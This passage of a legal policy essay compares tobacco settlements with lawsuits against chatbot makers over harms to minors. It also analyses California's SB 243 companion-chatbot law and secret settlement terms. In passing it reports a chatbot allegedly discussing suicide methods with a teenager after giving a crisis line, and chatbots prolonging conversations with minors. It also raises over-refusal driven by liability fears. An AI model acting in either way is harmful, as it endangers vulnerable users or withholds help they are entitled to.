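W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, objects mainly to how the states made these rules. He and Hersch argue that the payments were effectively a tax, which legislatures should have had to approve. A few attorneys general negotiated with the companies in secret. A federal agency that wanted the same rules would have had to publish a draft, accept public comments and study the costs and benefits. The result reflected the interests of the negotiators, none of whom represented smokers or new companies.

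Patrick Luff replies that it makes little sense to judge courts without comparing them to legislatures. For decades Congress had done little about cigarettes beyond modest limits on advertising. It had also exempted them from several health laws and subsidized tobacco farmers. Luff thinks courts were better than legislatures at bringing out information and less likely to deadlock. In *When All Else Fails*, Wagner (2006) makes a similar case for lawsuits over products whose makers conceal the dangers, since suing may be the only way to make those products safer.

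The two sides also measure the harm differently. Viscusi had calculated that smoking saves society about 32 cents a pack, mostly because people who die early collect less in pensions. Mississippi's lawyers called this kind of argument "ghoulish". Luff counts medical care and lost work, about $193 billion a year, and estimates that the litigation makes the industry pay only about a twentieth of that.

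Luff is right about the legislative alternative. Congress had just failed to pass a bill, and it didn't give the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes until 2009. But this doesn't excuse the secrecy, because the attorneys general could have published a draft and taken comments for a month. Instead, the American Cancer Society had to intervene in an Oregon court to oppose the deal, as its lawyer, Arthur LaFrance, recounts.

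### What lawsuits uncover and what settlements hide

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents before anyone has passed a law about its product. Minnesota's tobacco settlement put the industry's documents online, so later plaintiffs didn't have to fight for them. New Mexico's case made some of Meta's internal tests public.

A secret settlement can hide the evidence a lawsuit uncovers. Suppose the documents from one family's case would help ten other families win $5 million each. Keeping them sealed is worth up to $50 million to the company, so it can offer the first family a good deal more than its own claim is worth. The family may have good reason to accept, especially if a trial would mean hearing a child's last messages read aloud. But the other families then have to find the evidence themselves, and legislators can't see what went wrong.

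The terms of Character.AI's settlements with families are secret, which also hides any changes to the product. Other developers can't copy a safeguard from the terms, and outsiders can't check that one exists. A Florida law voids agreements to conceal a public hazard, but it is unclear whether it would apply to a chatbot.

Lawsuits are sometimes faster than legislation, but not reliably. Jane Doe got OpenAI to suspend an account within days, while the states needed almost three years to reach their settlement with Meta. A statute can cover the whole industry at once, but lawsuits bind one defendant at a time, which is why the Meta settlement has stricter terms that depend on what Meta's rivals do.

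### How Megan Garcia's case fed into a California law

Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. The next year she joined California Senator Steve Padilla at a press conference to call for SB 243, his bill on companion chatbots, and she testified for it at several hearings. After the Raines sued OpenAI, Padilla wrote to every California legislator about their son. The bill passed 33 to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office.

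Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Garcia's lawsuit had helped to produce public rules for a whole industry within 15 months. Her own case ended that same January on secret terms, so it set no public rules for the company she sued.

California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant like ChatGPT is probably covered if people use it as a companion, but companies could dispute that. Most of its duties are milder than what plaintiffs have sought or won in court:

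| Subject | SB 243 | In court |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Keep and publish a protocol; refer users to crisis services | The Raines: refuse, and end the conversation |
| Age | Extra duties only for users the company knows are minors | The Raines: check everyone's age |
| Long use | Remind minors to take a break every three hours | Florida: stop prolonging conversations |
| Sexual content | "Reasonable measures" against explicit images and against urging minors to have sex | New Mexico's order: prevent all romantic or sexualized interactions with minors |
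| Parents | Nothing | The Raines: require consent and send alerts |
| Checking | Yearly reports to the state from July 2027 | The Raines: quarterly outside audits |

The law requires a company to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, but it doesn't limit how often the protocol can fail or require any test of whether it works. So the law doesn't ensure, as Garcia said it did, that a companion chatbot won't be able to talk to a child about suicide. Given what clinicians say about withdrawing from suicidal people, it's good that the law doesn't ban the subject.

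In July 2025 the bill still required audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025), but the final law does not. Companies will instead report how often they referred users to crisis services. That number is hard to interpret, because it rises both when a classifier catches more people in danger and when it raises more false alarms.

The law's strongest feature is that injured users can sue. They can seek an injunction, lawyers' fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum payment partly solves Shavell's problem of harms too small to sue over. Because users can sue, judges will still have to decide what a good protocol looks like, so the statute moves some of the difficult questions back to court.

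### Does following the rules protect a company?

A company that breaks a safety statute often loses a negligence case on that point alone, but following the statute helps it much less. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. SB 243 preserves this rule by stating that its duties add to those under other laws and do not "relieve an operator" of them.

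In response to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had repeatedly pointed Adam toward help. Those referrals would have counted toward compliance with SB 243 if the law had been in force. But a jury could still find OpenAI negligent if the chatbot went on to discuss suicide methods after giving him a crisis line number.

Some states give companies more protection. Florida, for example, presumes that a product isn't defective if it met government safety rules intended to prevent the harm in question, though a plaintiff can rebut this. Such a presumption could reduce over-refusal, since uncertainty about what counts as negligent can make companies too cautious, as Shavell notes. But its value depends on the rule it is based on. If that rule were SB 243's suicide protocol, a company could qualify by having a document. A tested error rate would be a better basis because it at least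 measures a result.

For a company that didn't sign it, a settlement has less weight than a statute. The states' agreement with Meta doesn't bind OpenAI, and Meta admitted nothing by signing it. Federal evidence rules also bar using a settlement to prove or disprove a disputed claim, though courts disagree about how far that bar extends to other cases.

A plaintiff can get around this by showing the jury the product instead of the agreement. Once Meta's apps use an age check with a certified error rate of 3 percent, another developer will struggle to argue that no such check exists. A developer that has installed the same check can cite it as evidence of care, though the jury may still expect more from a developer whose chatbot talks to teenagers about suicide.
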